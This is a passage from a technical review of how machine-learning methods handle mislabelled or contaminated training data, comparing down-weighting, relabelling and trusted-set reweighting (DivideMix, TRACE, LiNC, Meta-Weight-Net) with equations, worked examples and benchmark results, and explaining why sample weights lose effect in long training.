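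*RoCA* also tests a "soft boundary", which lets a chosen fraction of the samples lie outside the normal region. The published loss adds the score at the boundary to the average excess of the samples beyond it, which equals the average score of those samples. Training therefore pulls only the most suspicious samples towards the normal region, the opposite of down-weighting them. That may be why the soft boundary did worse than no defence on AIOps, at 40.6%, although it had the highest average on SWaT. Kim and colleagues tested a soft boundary for Deep SVDD, set to the true contamination ratio, and it did worse than plain Deep SVDD on six of seven datasets.

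Das and Bhuyan combine labels and weights. Their detector computes a standardised anomaly score $Z$ for each image, and a separate branch of the network estimates the probability $p$ that the image is anomalous. The loss is

$$(1-p)\,|Z| + p\,\max(0,\,5-Z).$$

The first term pulls the score towards 0, and the second pushes it up to at least 5. Between 0 and 5, with $p$ held fixed, the slope of the loss is $(1-p) - p = 1-2p$. The soft label therefore acts as a weight that falls from 1 for a certainly normal image ($p = 0$) to −1 for a certain anomaly ($p = 1$). At $p = 0.5$ the weight is 0 and the image has no effect. The method also multiplies the whole loss by the loss-based weights described in the previous section, so a doubtful image has less influence in either direction.

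With 20% contamination, this combination reached 92.9% on MVTec, compared with 87.3% for an earlier method with the same kind of soft labels and weights, and 81.6% for soft LOE. However, it had ten real, labelled anomalies per product category, which LOE did not. The LOE result is also hard to interpret, because Qiu and colleagues reported 93.6% for soft LOE on the same dataset at the same contamination ratio. The two experiments used image features from different networks, which may have affected the results more than the treatment of suspected anomalies did.

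False anomaly labels can also arise without any ranking of suspects, when a detector learns from synthetic anomalies made by distorting training samples. In *Robust and Explainable Detector of Time Series Anomaly via Augmenting Multiclass Pseudo-Anomalies*, Obata, Matsubara and Sakurai (2025) point out that some distorted samples, which they call false anomalies, still look normal, for instance when the distortion smooths a stretch that was already smooth. Their detector learns to tell eleven kinds of distortion apart, uses soft labels for all of them, and discounts any kind that it keeps finding in ordinary data. Adding 5% contamination to UCR lowered its detection score by 1.8%, compared with 15.5% for a method that trains on hard labels. The two detectors differ in other ways, including the range of distortions, so soft labels may explain only part of the gap.

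## Mislabelled examples in classification: new labels, lower weights or both

An anomaly detector that relabels a suspect sample uses it as an example of what to avoid. A classifier can gain more from relabelling, because usually only the label of a mislabelled photograph is wrong, and a weight of 0 discards a good picture. In *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026) therefore object to dropping all suspect samples.

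Discarding mislabelled examples can waste considerable information. In *LiLAW*, Moturu, Muzammil and colleagues (2025) took an image network already trained on another dataset and trained its last two layers on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Test accuracy was 80.9% with correct labels, 75.2% with half of the labels replaced at random, and 74.3% with only the correctly labelled half of the images. Even with perfect detection, removing the mislabelled images would therefore not have improved accuracy here, but correcting their labels could have raised it by almost six percentage points.

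Wrong labels did little harm in this experiment because most of the network stayed fixed. When the whole network was trained, accuracy with half of the labels wrong fell to 46.3%, so removal would probably have helped. Training on the clean half also gave better results by a looser measure, how often the right class was among the network's five most likely (94.9%, compared with 92.6% for the noisy full set). However, removal loses whatever the network could have learned from the discarded images, which relabelling can recover if the new labels are right.

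### DivideMix

The best-known method for reusing suspect images dates from 2020, when Li, Socher and Hoi published *DivideMix*. It treats the labels it distrusts as missing and then applies semi-supervised learning, which trains on a mixture of labelled and unlabelled samples. The procedure is as follows:

1. Train two networks briefly on all the labels, and stop before they memorise the wrong ones.
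2. Compute every sample's loss under one network and fit two Gaussian curves to the losses. The probability $c$ that a sample belongs to the low-loss curve is its cleanliness score.
3. Pass the scores to the other network, which treats samples with a high $c$ as labelled and the rest as unlabelled.
4. For each labelled sample, mix the observed label $y$ with the network's prediction $p$ to get $cy + (1-c)p$, and sharpen the result, which means making its largest probabilities larger.
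5. For each unlabelled sample, ignore the observed label and use the sharpened average of both networks' predictions.
6. Blend random pairs of images and their targets, for instance 70% of one and 30% of the other, and train on the blends.
7. Do the same with the networks' roles exchanged, and return to step 2 for the next epoch.

The networks exchange scores because a network that chose its own training samples would tend to repeat its own mistakes.

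*Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (Fan and Li, 2026) lists published results on CIFAR-10. DivideMix scored 95.7% with 20% random label errors and 92.9% with 80%. Over the same range, JoCoR, which trains only on samples with a small loss, fell from 89.4% to 25.8%. At 80% noise, only about 10,000 of the 50,000 training images have the right label, so a method that drops the others has little left to learn from. DivideMix can still use them as unlabelled images. Its networks can find the right classes because the errors are spread evenly, so a truck is labelled "truck" 20% of the time and given each wrong label only about 9% of the time. Besides relabelling images, DivideMix blends them, and the blending probably helped too.

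### Confirmation bias

A network that trains on its own labels can become more confident in its mistakes, a process called confirmation bias. Suppose it gives a photograph of a cat a 45% probability of being a dog, 40% of being a cat and 15% of being a fox. With a hard pseudo-label of "dog", the slope of the loss with respect to the "dog" score is $0.45 - 1 = -0.55$, so training makes that class more probable. After a few updates the network may be 90% confident in "dog" without any new evidence about the photograph. A rule that accepts only confident pseudo-labels would have rejected the label at the start but would now accept it.

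Sharpened soft labels produce the same drift more slowly. A common setting squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, which turns 45%, 40% and 15% into 53%, 42% and 6%. The slope for "dog" is then about −0.08, a seventh of the slope with a hard label. An unsharpened prediction causes no drift, because mixing it into the label only lowers the sample's weight.

Arazo, Ortego and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) that networks trained with plain pseudo-labelling can overfit to their own wrong labels. Their networks had correct labels for some images and produced pseudo-labels for the rest. The researchers reduced the overfitting by blending pairs of images, as DivideMix also does, and by keeping a minimum number of correctly labelled images in every batch. The second remedy is harder to apply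 when any of the given labels may be wrong.

### One score for two decisions

Fan and Li object to the way DivideMix and similar methods mix the two labels. If $q$ is the pseudo-label, the target is

$$t = c\,y + (1-c)\,q.$$

The score $c$ measures only how far to trust the observed label, but a low $c$ automatically gives the pseudo-label most of the weight, even if the pseudo-label is no better than a guess. Both labels can be wrong, because the network that produced the pseudo-label learned from the same faulty labels.

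Their main evidence comes from CIFAR-100N, a version of CIFAR-100 in which human annotators gave 40.2% of the images a wrong label. Among the samples that a standard score rated as clean, the pseudo-label was right for only 74.7% and wrong with high confidence for 19.2%. When a sample in this group was mislabelled, the pseudo-label repeated the wrong label 99.7% of the time.

These figures reflect a failure to detect wrong labels more than a fault in the mixing rule. For samples rated clean, the observed label already has most of the weight, and if the pseudo-label matches it, dividing the weight differently doesn't change the target. Fan and Li's counts for their own method support this interpretation. The method gave a low reliability score to only 9,993 of 20,100 wrong labels, so about half passed as acceptable.

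The mixing rule matters more for samples flagged as suspect. Fan and Li's method flagged 10,466 samples on CIFAR-100N, and 95% of them were mislabelled. For those mislabelled samples, the pseudo-label was correct in 60.4% of cases, repeated the original wrong label in 4.9%, and gave a different wrong label in 34.7%.

Fan and Li trace the problem to the later layers of a network, which produce its predictions. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with half the labels wrong and compared each mislabelled image's features with the average features of its true class and of its labelled class. In the first block of layers, 29.0% of these images were closer to the average for the wrong class, compared with 99.7% in the last block. The pattern did not hold in MobileNetV2, a small network, where the figure for the last block was only 20.9%.

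### Separate weights for the observed label and the pseudo-label

Fan and Li's alternative, TRACE, scores the two labels separately. The reliability of the observed label, $s_{\text{obs}}$, is a mixture of two quantities. By default, 70% is the usual loss-based probability and 30% measures whether the sample keeps the same neighbours from the early layers to the late ones. TRACE halves this score if its two networks predict different classes. The reliability of the pseudo-label, $s_{\text{pseudo}}$, is the largest probability it contains. The weights of the two labels are then

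$$a = s_{\text{obs}}, \qquad b = (1-s_{\text{obs}})\,s_{\text{pseudo}},$$

and the training target and sample weight are

$$t = \frac{a\,y + b\,q}{a+b}, \qquad w = a+b.$$

Cross-entropy is linear in its target, so multiplying the loss on $t$ by $w$ gives $a$ times the loss on the observed label plus $b$ times the loss on the pseudo-label. (TRACE also keeps $w$ from falling below 0.2 and rescales the weights in each batch to average 1.)

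Suppose $s_{\text{obs}} = 0.1$. The older rule gives the observed label a weight of 0.1 and the pseudo-label a weight of 0.9, regardless of the pseudo-label's confidence. Under TRACE, a pseudo-label with 90% confidence gets a weight of $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, so the sample has a total weight of 0.91. A pseudo-label with 30% confidence gets 0.27, for a total of 0.37. TRACE therefore relabels a sample when confidence in the pseudo-label is high and mostly down-weights it when confidence is low.

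This design needs the total weight. Without it, the two shares of the target must still add up to 1, so a low-confidence pseudo-label increases the share of the observed label, even though TRACE treats that label as unreliable. In the example, the observed label's share rises from 10% under the older rule to $0.1/0.37$, or 27%.

However, confidence is a weak test of a pseudo-label, because confirmation bias raises confidence without making the label more accurate. Fan and Li acknowledge that their score does not guarantee that a label is correct. On CIFAR-100 with 50% random errors, TRACE reduced the share of high-confidence pseudo-labels that were wrong from 8.9% to 6.2%.

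They also give a simple argument for when a pseudo-label deserves more weight, based on the ratio of expected correct supervision to expected incorrect supervision. For a fixed weight on the observed label, giving the pseudo-label more weight improves this ratio only if the pseudo-label is more likely to be right than the observed label. The suspects on CIFAR-100N easily meet this condition, since 57.8% of their pseudo-labels were right, compared with 4.5% of their observed labels. But the condition only compares the two labels with each other, and a pseudo-label that meets it may still be worse than leaving the sample out. Beating removal is harder. In the two-class calculation earlier, a new label had to be right more than half of the time, and usually far more often, to do so.

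### What each part of TRACE adds

To measure the parts separately, Fan and Li added them to RoLR, a 2023 method that mixes labels by the older rule. They used CIFAR-100 with 50% random errors. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Version | Best epoch | Average of last ten epochs |
|---|---|---|
| RoLR | 75.68 | 74.71 |
| New score for the observed label | 76.22 | 75.43 |
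| Coupled, $b = 1-s_{\text{obs}}$ | 76.58 | 75.86 |
| Decoupled, $b = (1-s_{\text{obs}})\,s_{\text{pseudo}}$ | 76.89 | 76.10 |
| Decoupled, with the sample weight | 76.95 | 76.22 |

The full method gained 1.27 points at the best epoch, of which 0.90 came before decoupling. Checking the pseudo-label separately added 0.31, and the sample weight added 0.06, or six images in a test set of 10,000. Fan and Li give no error bars. The second and third versions also appear to follow the same rule, yet they differ by 0.36 points, so a gain of 0.31 could come from an implementation detail.

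Another of their experiments gives even less support to strong down-weighting. When they removed the lower limit of 0.2 on the sample weight, the best accuracy was 76.63%, compared with 76.89% without sample weights. Raising the limit to 0.4 gave 76.79%. In this setting, lowering the weight of samples with two unreliable labels made almost no difference at best and may have done slight harm.

*Learning to Bootstrap* (L2B) had already dropped the rule that the two weights must add up to 1. It gives each sample one weight for the loss on its observed label and another for the loss on its pseudo-label, so it too can relabel a sample, down-weight it or do some of both. L2B learns these weights by checking which values help on a separate validation set, rather than calculating them from confidence. The next section examines this approach. Fan and Li list results for adding each method to DivideMix.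 On CIFAR-100 with 50% random errors, L2B raised accuracy from 74.2% to 74.9% and TRACE raised it to 75.1%. On Clothing1M, the clothing photographs with real labelling errors, L2B raised accuracy from 74.8% to 76.1% and TRACE raised it to 77.6%. The evaluation procedures differed, so these figures are not enough to show which method sets the weights better.

### Random errors and human errors

Most of the large improvements in pseudo-labels were reported on data with artificial noise. The next table compares RoLR with and without TRACE on CIFAR-100. The pseudo-label column covers only samples that each method correctly flagged as mislabelled.

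| Errors | Correct pseudo-labels | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20% random | 76.5 → 93.0 | 78.6 → 80.4 |
| 50% random | 72.9 → 84.7 | 74.6 → 76.2 |
| 80% random | 42.4 → 54.1 | 66.2 → 68.0 |
| 40% human | 59.7 → 60.4 | 62.3 → 63.1 |

TRACE's pseudo-labels were 12 to 17 points more accurate than RoLR's when the label errors were random, and 0.7 points more accurate when the errors were human. Each method selected its own suspect examples, so some of the difference may come from TRACE selecting easier ones.

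Human errors are harder to correct than random ones because they follow a pattern. Annotators confuse classes that look alike, and a network can learn the same confusion. Random errors are spread over all the classes, so the correct label stands out among similar images. On CIFAR-10N, where annotators chose among only ten classes, pseudo-labels were already 93.8% accurate in the noisiest version, and TRACE raised their accuracy to 95.8%.

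Better pseudo-labels also improved the final classifier surprisingly little. With 20% random errors, pseudo-label accuracy rose by 16.5 points but test accuracy by only 1.8. With human errors, pseudo-label accuracy rose by 0.7 points and test accuracy by 0.8. Some of TRACE's benefit must have another source, perhaps more accurate assessment of the observed labels.

Fan and Li looked for the same problem in 800 images from Clothing1M, using labels from the language model GPT-5.6 as a reference. Among images rated clean, the pseudo-label agreed with the observed label 93% of the time but with the reference only 80% of the time. GPT-5.6 also makes mistakes, so the gap may overstate the error rate. Still, it suggests that the problem is not limited to CIFAR-100N.

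### From a lower weight to a new label

Weighting and relabelling can also follow each other in time. Moturu, Taati and Goldenberg (2026), in *LiNC*, give every sample a trust value $u$, which starts at 1, and train towards the target $u\,y + (1-u)\,p$, where $p$ is the network's current prediction. Because $p$ counts as fixed, this is the same as giving the sample a weight of $u$. Training adjusts the trust values along with the network, using the slope

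$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial u} = -\log p_y - H(p), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k.$$

The first term is the loss on the observed label. The entropy $H(p)$ is the loss that the network would expect on average if its own probabilities were right. Trust therefore falls when a label is more surprising than the network expects labels for that image to be. (A small decay term also pulls all the trust values down.)

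The handwritten 3 from earlier has probabilities of 95% for "3", 1% for "8" and 0.5% for each other digit, which gives an entropy of 0.31. The label "8" has a loss of 4.61, so the slope is +4.3 and trust drops sharply. The label "3" has a loss of 0.05, so the slope is −0.26 and trust rises.

The method treats ambiguous images more gently. If the network divides its probability equally among all ten digits, the slope is 0 for any label. If it gives two classes 50% and 40% and a third 10%, the loss on the runner-up is 0.92, just below the entropy of 0.94, so trust in the runner-up label still rises slightly. The LiNC paper states that trust falls whenever the network disagrees with the label, but close calls like this one are a helpful exception.

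After five epochs, LiNC fits three Gaussian curves to the trust values and sorts the samples into noisy, ambiguous and clean groups. For the next five epochs, it uses the network's own predictions as targets for the noisy group. If those targets are treated as fixed, they have no effect on training, so this phase amounts to removing the noisy group. LiNC then relabels each noisy sample with the network's most probable class, as a hard label, and trains on the new labels for the remaining 60 epochs. The ambiguous group keeps its labels. With only two curves, LiNC tended to change many correct labels.

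Moturu and colleagues tested this on ten collections of medical images with 10% to 50% random label errors. On average, LiNC was 1.31 points better than standard training at the best epoch and 12.14 points better at the last. Standard training lost 13.1 points after its peak as it memorised wrong labels, while LiNC lost only 2.3. So LiNC mainly protects against training for too long. Someone with enough clean data to stop standard training at the right moment would get most of that benefit without relabelling anything.

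Relabelling clearly reduced accuracy in one case where few labels were wrong. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, with 10% of the labels wrong, last-epoch accuracy was 95.4% for standard training and 91.5% for LiNC. Moturu and colleagues point out that the three curves always produce a "noisy" group, even if hardly any labels are wrong. They compare LiNC's accuracy only with that of standard training, so their results do not show whether the new labels add anything to the earlier weighting and removal.

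### Weighting methods against correction methods

LiLAW, the method that Moturu, Muzammil and colleagues developed, changes only the sample weights. For an observed label with probability $p_y$ and a most likely class with probability $p_{\max}$, the weight is

$$w = \sigma(\alpha p_y - p_{\max}) + \sigma(p_{\max} - \beta p_y) + e^{-(\delta p_y - p_{\max})^2/2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The three terms are meant to respond to easy, hard and moderately difficult samples. Training adjusts $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\delta$ after every batch to lower the weighted loss on some validation data, which may itself contain wrong labels. In the CIFAR-100 experiment with half of the labels wrong, LiLAW raised accuracy from 75.2% to 76.6%, still well short of the 80.9% that correct labels gave.

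LiLAW can give a mislabelled sample more weight than a correct one, so it is not a clean test of down-weighting. At its starting values ($\alpha = 10$, $\beta = 2$, $\delta = 6$), the handwritten 3 gets a weight of 1.28 with the label "3" and 1.69 with the label "8". The first term alone identifies mislabelled samples with an AUC of 98.4% after three epochs on CIFAR-100, but the total weight reaches only 71.0%.

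Moturu and colleagues collected published results on Clothing1M for the same type of network. Standard training scored 69.2%. Among methods that weight samples, LiLAW scored 71.4% and an older method that weights each sample individually scored 70.5%. Among methods that change labels, SEAL, which retrains on averaged earlier predictions, scored 70.6%. LRT, which replaces a label when the network finds another class much more likely, scored 71.7%, and a method that alternates between updating the network and updating the labels scored 72.2%. The methods that change labels scored slightly higher overall, but the ranges overlap and the figures come from different papers.

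The difference is larger when most labels are wrong. *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (Birrell and Ebrahimi, 2025) uses weights proportional to $e^{-l_i/\lambda}$, the exponential form from the section on normality. Its method, ANTIDOTE, adjusts $\lambda$ during training to limit how far the weights depart from equality. A limit of $\log\frac{1}{1-r}$ allows it to ignore at most a fraction $r$ of the samples. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy fell from 90.3% with 20% random errors to 60.7% with 80%. DivideMix lost less than three points over the same range. The training setups differ, but weights alone cannot recover the information in the 40,000 mislabelled images.

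Systematic errors can reverse the ranking of methods. With 40% of CIFAR-100 labels switched to a related class, ANTIDOTE scored 57.9% and DivideMix 52.3%, although DivideMix reaches 74.2% on the same dataset with 50% random errors. If a network learns the systematic errors, the mislabelled examples have low losses and DivideMix accepts them as clean. Relabelling can still work with this type of error, since RoLR scored 76.1%.

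The amount of data per class may matter too. Zong, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Noise-Robust Bidirectional Learning with Dynamic Sample Reweighting*, weight each sample by the probability that a second output of their network gives to its observed label. They train this output on which classes an image does not belong to, which makes it less prone to memorise wrong labels. On the noisiest human labels for CIFAR-10N, their method reached 95.2% accuracy, compared with 92.6% for DivideMix. On CIFAR-100N, they report no improvement over DivideMix's 71.1%. They suggest that weighting loses some useful information, and that this matters more with CIFAR-100N's 500 training images per class than with CIFAR-10N's 5,000. This explanation is only plausible, because they had not tuned their settings for CIFAR-100N and their method includes several other techniques.

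The same comparison shows how much the training setup matters. Fan and Li list DivideMix at 55.2% on CIFAR-100N, 16 points below the figure in Zong and colleagues' report, and even their best combination with TRACE reaches only 66.6%. Differences between networks may explain much of this gap, which is far larger than the gap of about one point between the best weighting method and the best correction method on Clothing1M.

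### Images that fit none of the classes

Relabelling works only if the correct label is one of the classifier's classes. A search engine may return a cartoon or a company logo for "jaguar", and an animal classifier has no correct class for either. Giving such images confident pseudo-labels would introduce new errors. Fan and Li leave this case out of TRACE and note that handling it would require a way to reject images.

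Sun and colleagues sort suspect images into two groups by comparing their network's predictions for two differently distorted copies of each image. If the predictions agree closely, they assume that the image belongs to one of the known classes and give it a soft pseudo-label. This label favours several of the most likely classes, because the single most likely one may be wrong. They generate the pseudo-labels using a running average of the network's past parameters, which changes more slowly than the network itself.

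If the predictions diverge, the method treats the image as fitting no class and trains the network only on what the image is not. It picks the least likely class $k$ and uses the loss $-\log(1-p_k)$. The slope of this loss with respect to the score for class $k$ is $p_k$, which is close to 0 because $k$ is the least likely class. If $p_k$ is 0.001, the slope is about a thousandth of that for a mislabelled image trained on its given label when the predicted probability of that label is near 0. Training on a "negative" label therefore has nearly the same effect as removing these images.

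The sorting can make two kinds of error. The network may give inconsistent predictions for a difficult photograph of a real jaguar, and it then learns almost nothing from that photograph. If it consistently classifies a logo as a leopard, the logo gets that false label and full weight in training.

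## Weights learned from a small trusted set, and whether they outlast long training

Most of the methods so far judge a sample by the network's own losses or predictions, which become misleading once the network has learned the errors. A high loss may also come from either a wrong label, which calls for a lower weight, or a rare class, which calls for a higher one. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, argue that a flawed training set alone is not enough to tell these cases apart. They use a small trusted set of samples known to be clean, and raise the weight of a training sample if learning from it improves the network's performance on the trusted set.

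### A trial step for every batch

The method repeats these steps for each batch of training samples:

1. Give each sample $i$ a provisional weight $\epsilon_i$ and take a trial training step.
2. Compute the loss on the trusted samples after the trial step.
3. Work out how this loss would change if each $\epsilon_i$ rose slightly from 0.
4. Weight each sample by how much it would lower the trusted loss, or give it 0 if it would raise that loss. Rescale the weights to add up to 1.
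5. Undo the trial step and take a real one with these weights.

Let $g_i$ be the gradient of sample $i$'s loss, $g_v$ the gradient of the average trusted loss $L_v$, and $\alpha$ the step size. The trial step leads to the parameters

$$\hat\theta(\epsilon) = \theta - \alpha\sum_i \epsilon_i\, g_i,$$

and by the chain rule

$$\left.\frac{\partial L_v(\hat\theta)}{\partial \epsilon_i}\right|_{\epsilon=0} = -\alpha\, g_v\cdot g_i, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w_i \propto \max(0,\; g_v\cdot g_i).$$

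A sample's weight therefore grows with the inner product of its own gradient and the trusted gradient.

For a two-class network, each gradient is the slope $p-y$ multiplied by the gradient of the logit $z$. The inner product with a single trusted sample is then

$$(p_i-y_i)\,(p_v-y_v)\;\nabla z_i\cdot\nabla z_v.$$

The last factor measures how similar the network's representations of the two samples are. The suspect payment from earlier has the label "honest" and a slope of −0.6. If a very similar trusted payment is a known fraud, and the model also gives it a 0.4 probability of being honest, its slope is +0.4. With a similarity of 1, the product is −0.24, so the suspect payment gets a weight of 0. If the trusted payment were honest, the product would be +0.36 and the suspect payment would keep some weight.

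The same rule can also give weight to a new label. If the suspect payment had the label "fraud", its slope would be +0.4 and its product with the trusted fraud would be +0.16. *Learning to Bootstrap* gives the observed label and the pseudo-label separate weights, so it can lower the observed label's weight and raise the pseudo-label's. But a payment unlike anything in the trusted set has a similarity near 0, so it gets little weight whatever its label.

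Ren and colleagues estimate that the extra calculations triple the training time. On CIFAR-10 with 40% random label errors and 1,000 trusted images, their method raised accuracy from 68.0% to 86.9%. Random weights, which ignore the trusted set, reached 86.1%. The gap was larger on CIFAR-100, where their method reached 61.3% and random weights reached 58.0%. As in Bar and colleagues' experiments, much of the gain on random errors seems to come from disturbing the training.

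When 40% of the labels were changed to a single "background" class, learning weights from ten trusted images per class gave 86.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 69.5% for random weights. However, ordinary training reached 85.2% when Ren and colleagues stopped it early and then trained briefly on the same trusted images. The trusted images helped in this test, but using them to set weights was only slightly better than training on them directly.

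### A learned curve from loss to weight

*Meta-Weight-Net* (Shu, Xie and colleagues, 2019) uses the trusted set to learn a general weighting rule instead of a separate weight for each sample. A small network with one hidden layer takes a sample's loss and produces a weight between 0 and 1, and the same trial-step calculation adjusts this network. As the loss increased, the learned weight fell when labels were wrong at random and rose when some classes were rare. On Clothing1M it first rose and then fell, favouring moderately difficult images over both easy ones and those with very high loss.

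With 40% random label errors on CIFAR-100, Meta-Weight-Net reached 67.7% accuracy, compared with 60.8% for the method of Ren and colleagues. It also lost less accuracy when there were no errors, scoring 78.8%, compared with 80.0% for plain training and 73.0% for the older method. Shu and colleagues attribute the improvement to steadier weights, since the older method's weights fluctuate throughout training. However, Meta-Weight-Net always gives two samples with the same loss the same weight, even if one is mislabelled and the other is merely hard.

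Weighting is not always the best use of a trusted set. With 40% of CIFAR-100 labels flipped to one of two other classes, Meta-Weight-Net scored 58.6%. GLC, which uses the trusted set to estimate how often each class is mislabelled as each other class and corrects the loss accordingly, scored 62.2%.

### What a trusted set costs

Someone has to check the trusted labels by hand. Ren and colleagues needed few of them in the background-class experiment, where accuracy stopped improving after about 100 images and was two points lower with 15 images. Shu and colleagues used 7,000 trusted labels for Clothing1M.

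Which samples people check also matters. A training sample's weight hardly changes unless its gradient clearly agrees or conflicts with the gradient on the trusted set. In *Learning to Select Pivotal Samples for Meta Re-weighting*, Wu, Stein and colleagues (2023) therefore group the training samples by their gradients and have people check the sample nearest the centre of each group. They tested this on a two-class toy problem with 60% of the training labels flipped, so the six trusted points were the only reliable evidence of which class was which. Accuracy was 87.1%, compared with 62.9% when the trusted points were chosen at random, though another passage of the paper gives 92.0% and 56.3%.

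Ghosh and Lan (2021), in *Do We Really Need Gold Samples for Sample Weighting under Label Noise?*, asked whether the guiding set has to be clean at all. They trained Meta-Weight-Net with a guiding set that contained wrong labels, and measured its loss by absolute error instead of cross-entropy. Suppose an error process replaces a fraction $\rho$ of the guiding labels with labels drawn uniformly from all $K$ classes. The expected gradient is

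$$(1-\rho)\,\nabla l(y) + \frac{\rho}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\nabla l(c).$$

With absolute error, the losses for the $K$ possible labels add up to $2K-2$ whatever the network predicts. The sum therefore has a gradient of zero, so random label errors shrink the expected gradient without changing its direction.

The table gives test accuracy in per cent. "Two classes" means that labels flipped to one of two other classes, a pattern the proof does not cover.

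| Dataset (errors) | Clean guide, cross-entropy | Noisy guide, cross-entropy | Noisy guide, absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (40% random) | 90.4 | 88.8 | 90.8 |
| CIFAR-10 (60% random) | 86.5 | 84.3 | 86.3 |
| CIFAR-100 (40% random) | 70.4 | 63.0 | 70.8 |
| CIFAR-100 (60% random) | 63.3 | 55.8 | 63.8 |
| CIFAR-10 (40% to two classes) | 87.0 | 87.9 | 85.4 |
| CIFAR-100 (40% to two classes) | 57.4 | 56.5 | 57.4 |

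With random errors, the noisy guiding set combined with absolute error did as well as the clean set. Even with patterned errors, the clean set had little or no advantage.

One result casts doubt on whether the weights were responsible for the accuracy. With 20% of CIFAR-10 labels flipped to two classes, the weights learned from the noisy set with cross-entropy had an AUC of 25% for separating right labels from wrong ones, so mislabelled images tended to have higher weights. Test accuracy was still 90.7%, slightly above the 90.3% with a clean guiding set, whose weights had an AUC of 95%. If the weights were nearly equal, their order would hardly matter, and the accuracy must have come from something else.

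### Why the effect of a weight can fade

A more general objection applies to every method that gives suspect samples a small positive weight: in long training, the weights may stop mattering.

In the simplest case, with squared loss and samples that don't influence one another, the difference between a prediction and its label shrinks like $e^{-w_i t}$ over training time $t$, where $w_i$ is the sample's weight. The network takes ten times as long to fit a wrong label with a weight of 0.1 as with a weight of 1, but it still fits the label eventually.

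In classification, the loss never quite reaches zero, and the effect fades for a different reason. Define a sample's margin $m$ as its logit, with the sign reversed for samples labelled 0, so that the margin is positive when the prediction matches the label. For large margins, cross-entropy is close to $e^{-m}$, and

$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m+\log(1/w))}.$$

A weight of 0.01 is equivalent to adding $\log 100 \approx 4.6$ to the margin, a fixed amount that matters less as margins grow.

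Suppose a model with logit $ax+b$ trains on two points, one at $x = 1$ with label 1 and weight 1, and the other at $x = -1$ with label 0 and weight 0.01. Training drives $b$ towards 2.3, which is half of $\ln 100$, while $a$ keeps growing, so the boundary between the classes lies near $-2.3/a$. When $a = 5$, the boundary is at −0.46, closer to the down-weighted point. When $a = 10$, it is at −0.23, and with further training it approaches 0, where equal weights would have put it. This shift is slow because $a$ grows with the logarithm of training time, so going from 5 to 10 takes about 150 times as long as reaching 5.

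With more data, a linear classifier approaches the maximum-margin boundary, the one farthest from the nearest points on either side. This boundary depends on where the points are, not on their weights.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether class weights still affect deep networks after long training. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs on CIFAR-10, with class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights strongly affected predictions early on, but after 1,000 epochs they were no longer clearly related to the share of images classified as dogs. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of models that had the same class weights but different random starting points.

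The effect also faded when Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels. However, they weighted whole classes and did not give the flipped labels lower weights, so this is not a direct test of down-weighting suspects. The fading can also be slow. In their language experiment, they trained a model to recognise paraphrases, which normally takes three or four epochs, but with the more extreme weights its predictions took over 100 epochs to settle.

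### What the theorems assume

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, give a formal account of this fading and extend it to weights that training adjusts along with the model. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, prove a broad version in which the weights may change at every step. (ERM, empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary training with equal weights.)

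Their proof for linear models with the squared loss starts from the fact that every update is a weighted sum of the training inputs. If there are more parameters than samples and the inputs are linearly independent, such updates can reach only one solution that fits all the labels from a given starting point. The sample weights therefore affect the path and speed of training but not the final parameters. Zhai and colleagues illustrate this with six MNIST images and 784 parameters. Equal weights, weights that balance the classes and weights that adapt during training all led to the same parameters.

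The theorem has several conditions:

- Every sample's weight approaches a fixed limit above zero.
- The learning rate is small, and training continues for long enough to fit the data.
- The model is linear or a very wide, fully connected network. Such a network's parameters move so little that it behaves almost like a linear model.

For classification, the result without regularisation covers only linear models, because a network's parameters grow without limit and the linear approximation no longer holds. Zhai and colleagues studied groups that are rare in the training data, where every label may be correct. Failing to give a rare group lasting influence is a different problem from failing to suppress a wrong label, although the same mathematics applies to both.

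### Ways to keep weights effective

Stopping training early is the simplest way to preserve the effect of weights, because they change how quickly a network fits each sample. Partway through training, the network may have learned most of the clean samples but few of the down-weighted ones. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), weights can still improve generalisation in finite training through their effect on the margin and on the balance between the training and target data. Zhai and colleagues caution that in real applications with shifts between groups, weighting rarely did much better than ordinary training, even with early stopping.

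Regularisation can also preserve the effect. An L2 penalty, which punishes large parameters, stops $a$ from growing in the two-point example, so the boundary stays closer to the down-weighted point. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty and batch normalisation each restored some of the effect. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training and does not penalise large parameters, did not. But with a penalty, the influence of a weight depends on the penalty's strength, and there is no obvious way to choose one to suit the other.

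Zhai and colleagues prove that the penalty has to be strong enough to worsen the fit to the training data, or the model stays close to the unweighted one. In their six-image experiment, a penalty of 0.1 made no difference to the comparison between the weighted and unweighted solutions. A penalty of 10 kept the two solutions different, but the training loss no longer reached zero. This worse fit is a drawback when all the labels are right, but it may help with contaminated data, because the network ought not to fit the wrong labels.

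Another option, which Zhai and colleagues take from earlier work, is a loss that falls more slowly than $e^{-m}$. With a loss of $1/m$ at large margins, a weight changes the ratio of the margins instead of their difference, and that effect does not fade as the margins grow. In the two-point example, the down-weighted point's margin stays at about 22% of the other's ($0.01^{1/3}$), and the boundary stays near −0.65. But the down-weighted point still ends up on the side its label requires, so if that label is wrong, the network has still memorised it.

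A weight of exactly 0 avoids the problem because the sample then has no effect, however long training lasts. Experiments by Byrd and Lipton support this distinction, since removing part of a class had a lasting effect on their network's predictions but lowering the class's weight did not.

### Three phases of learned weights

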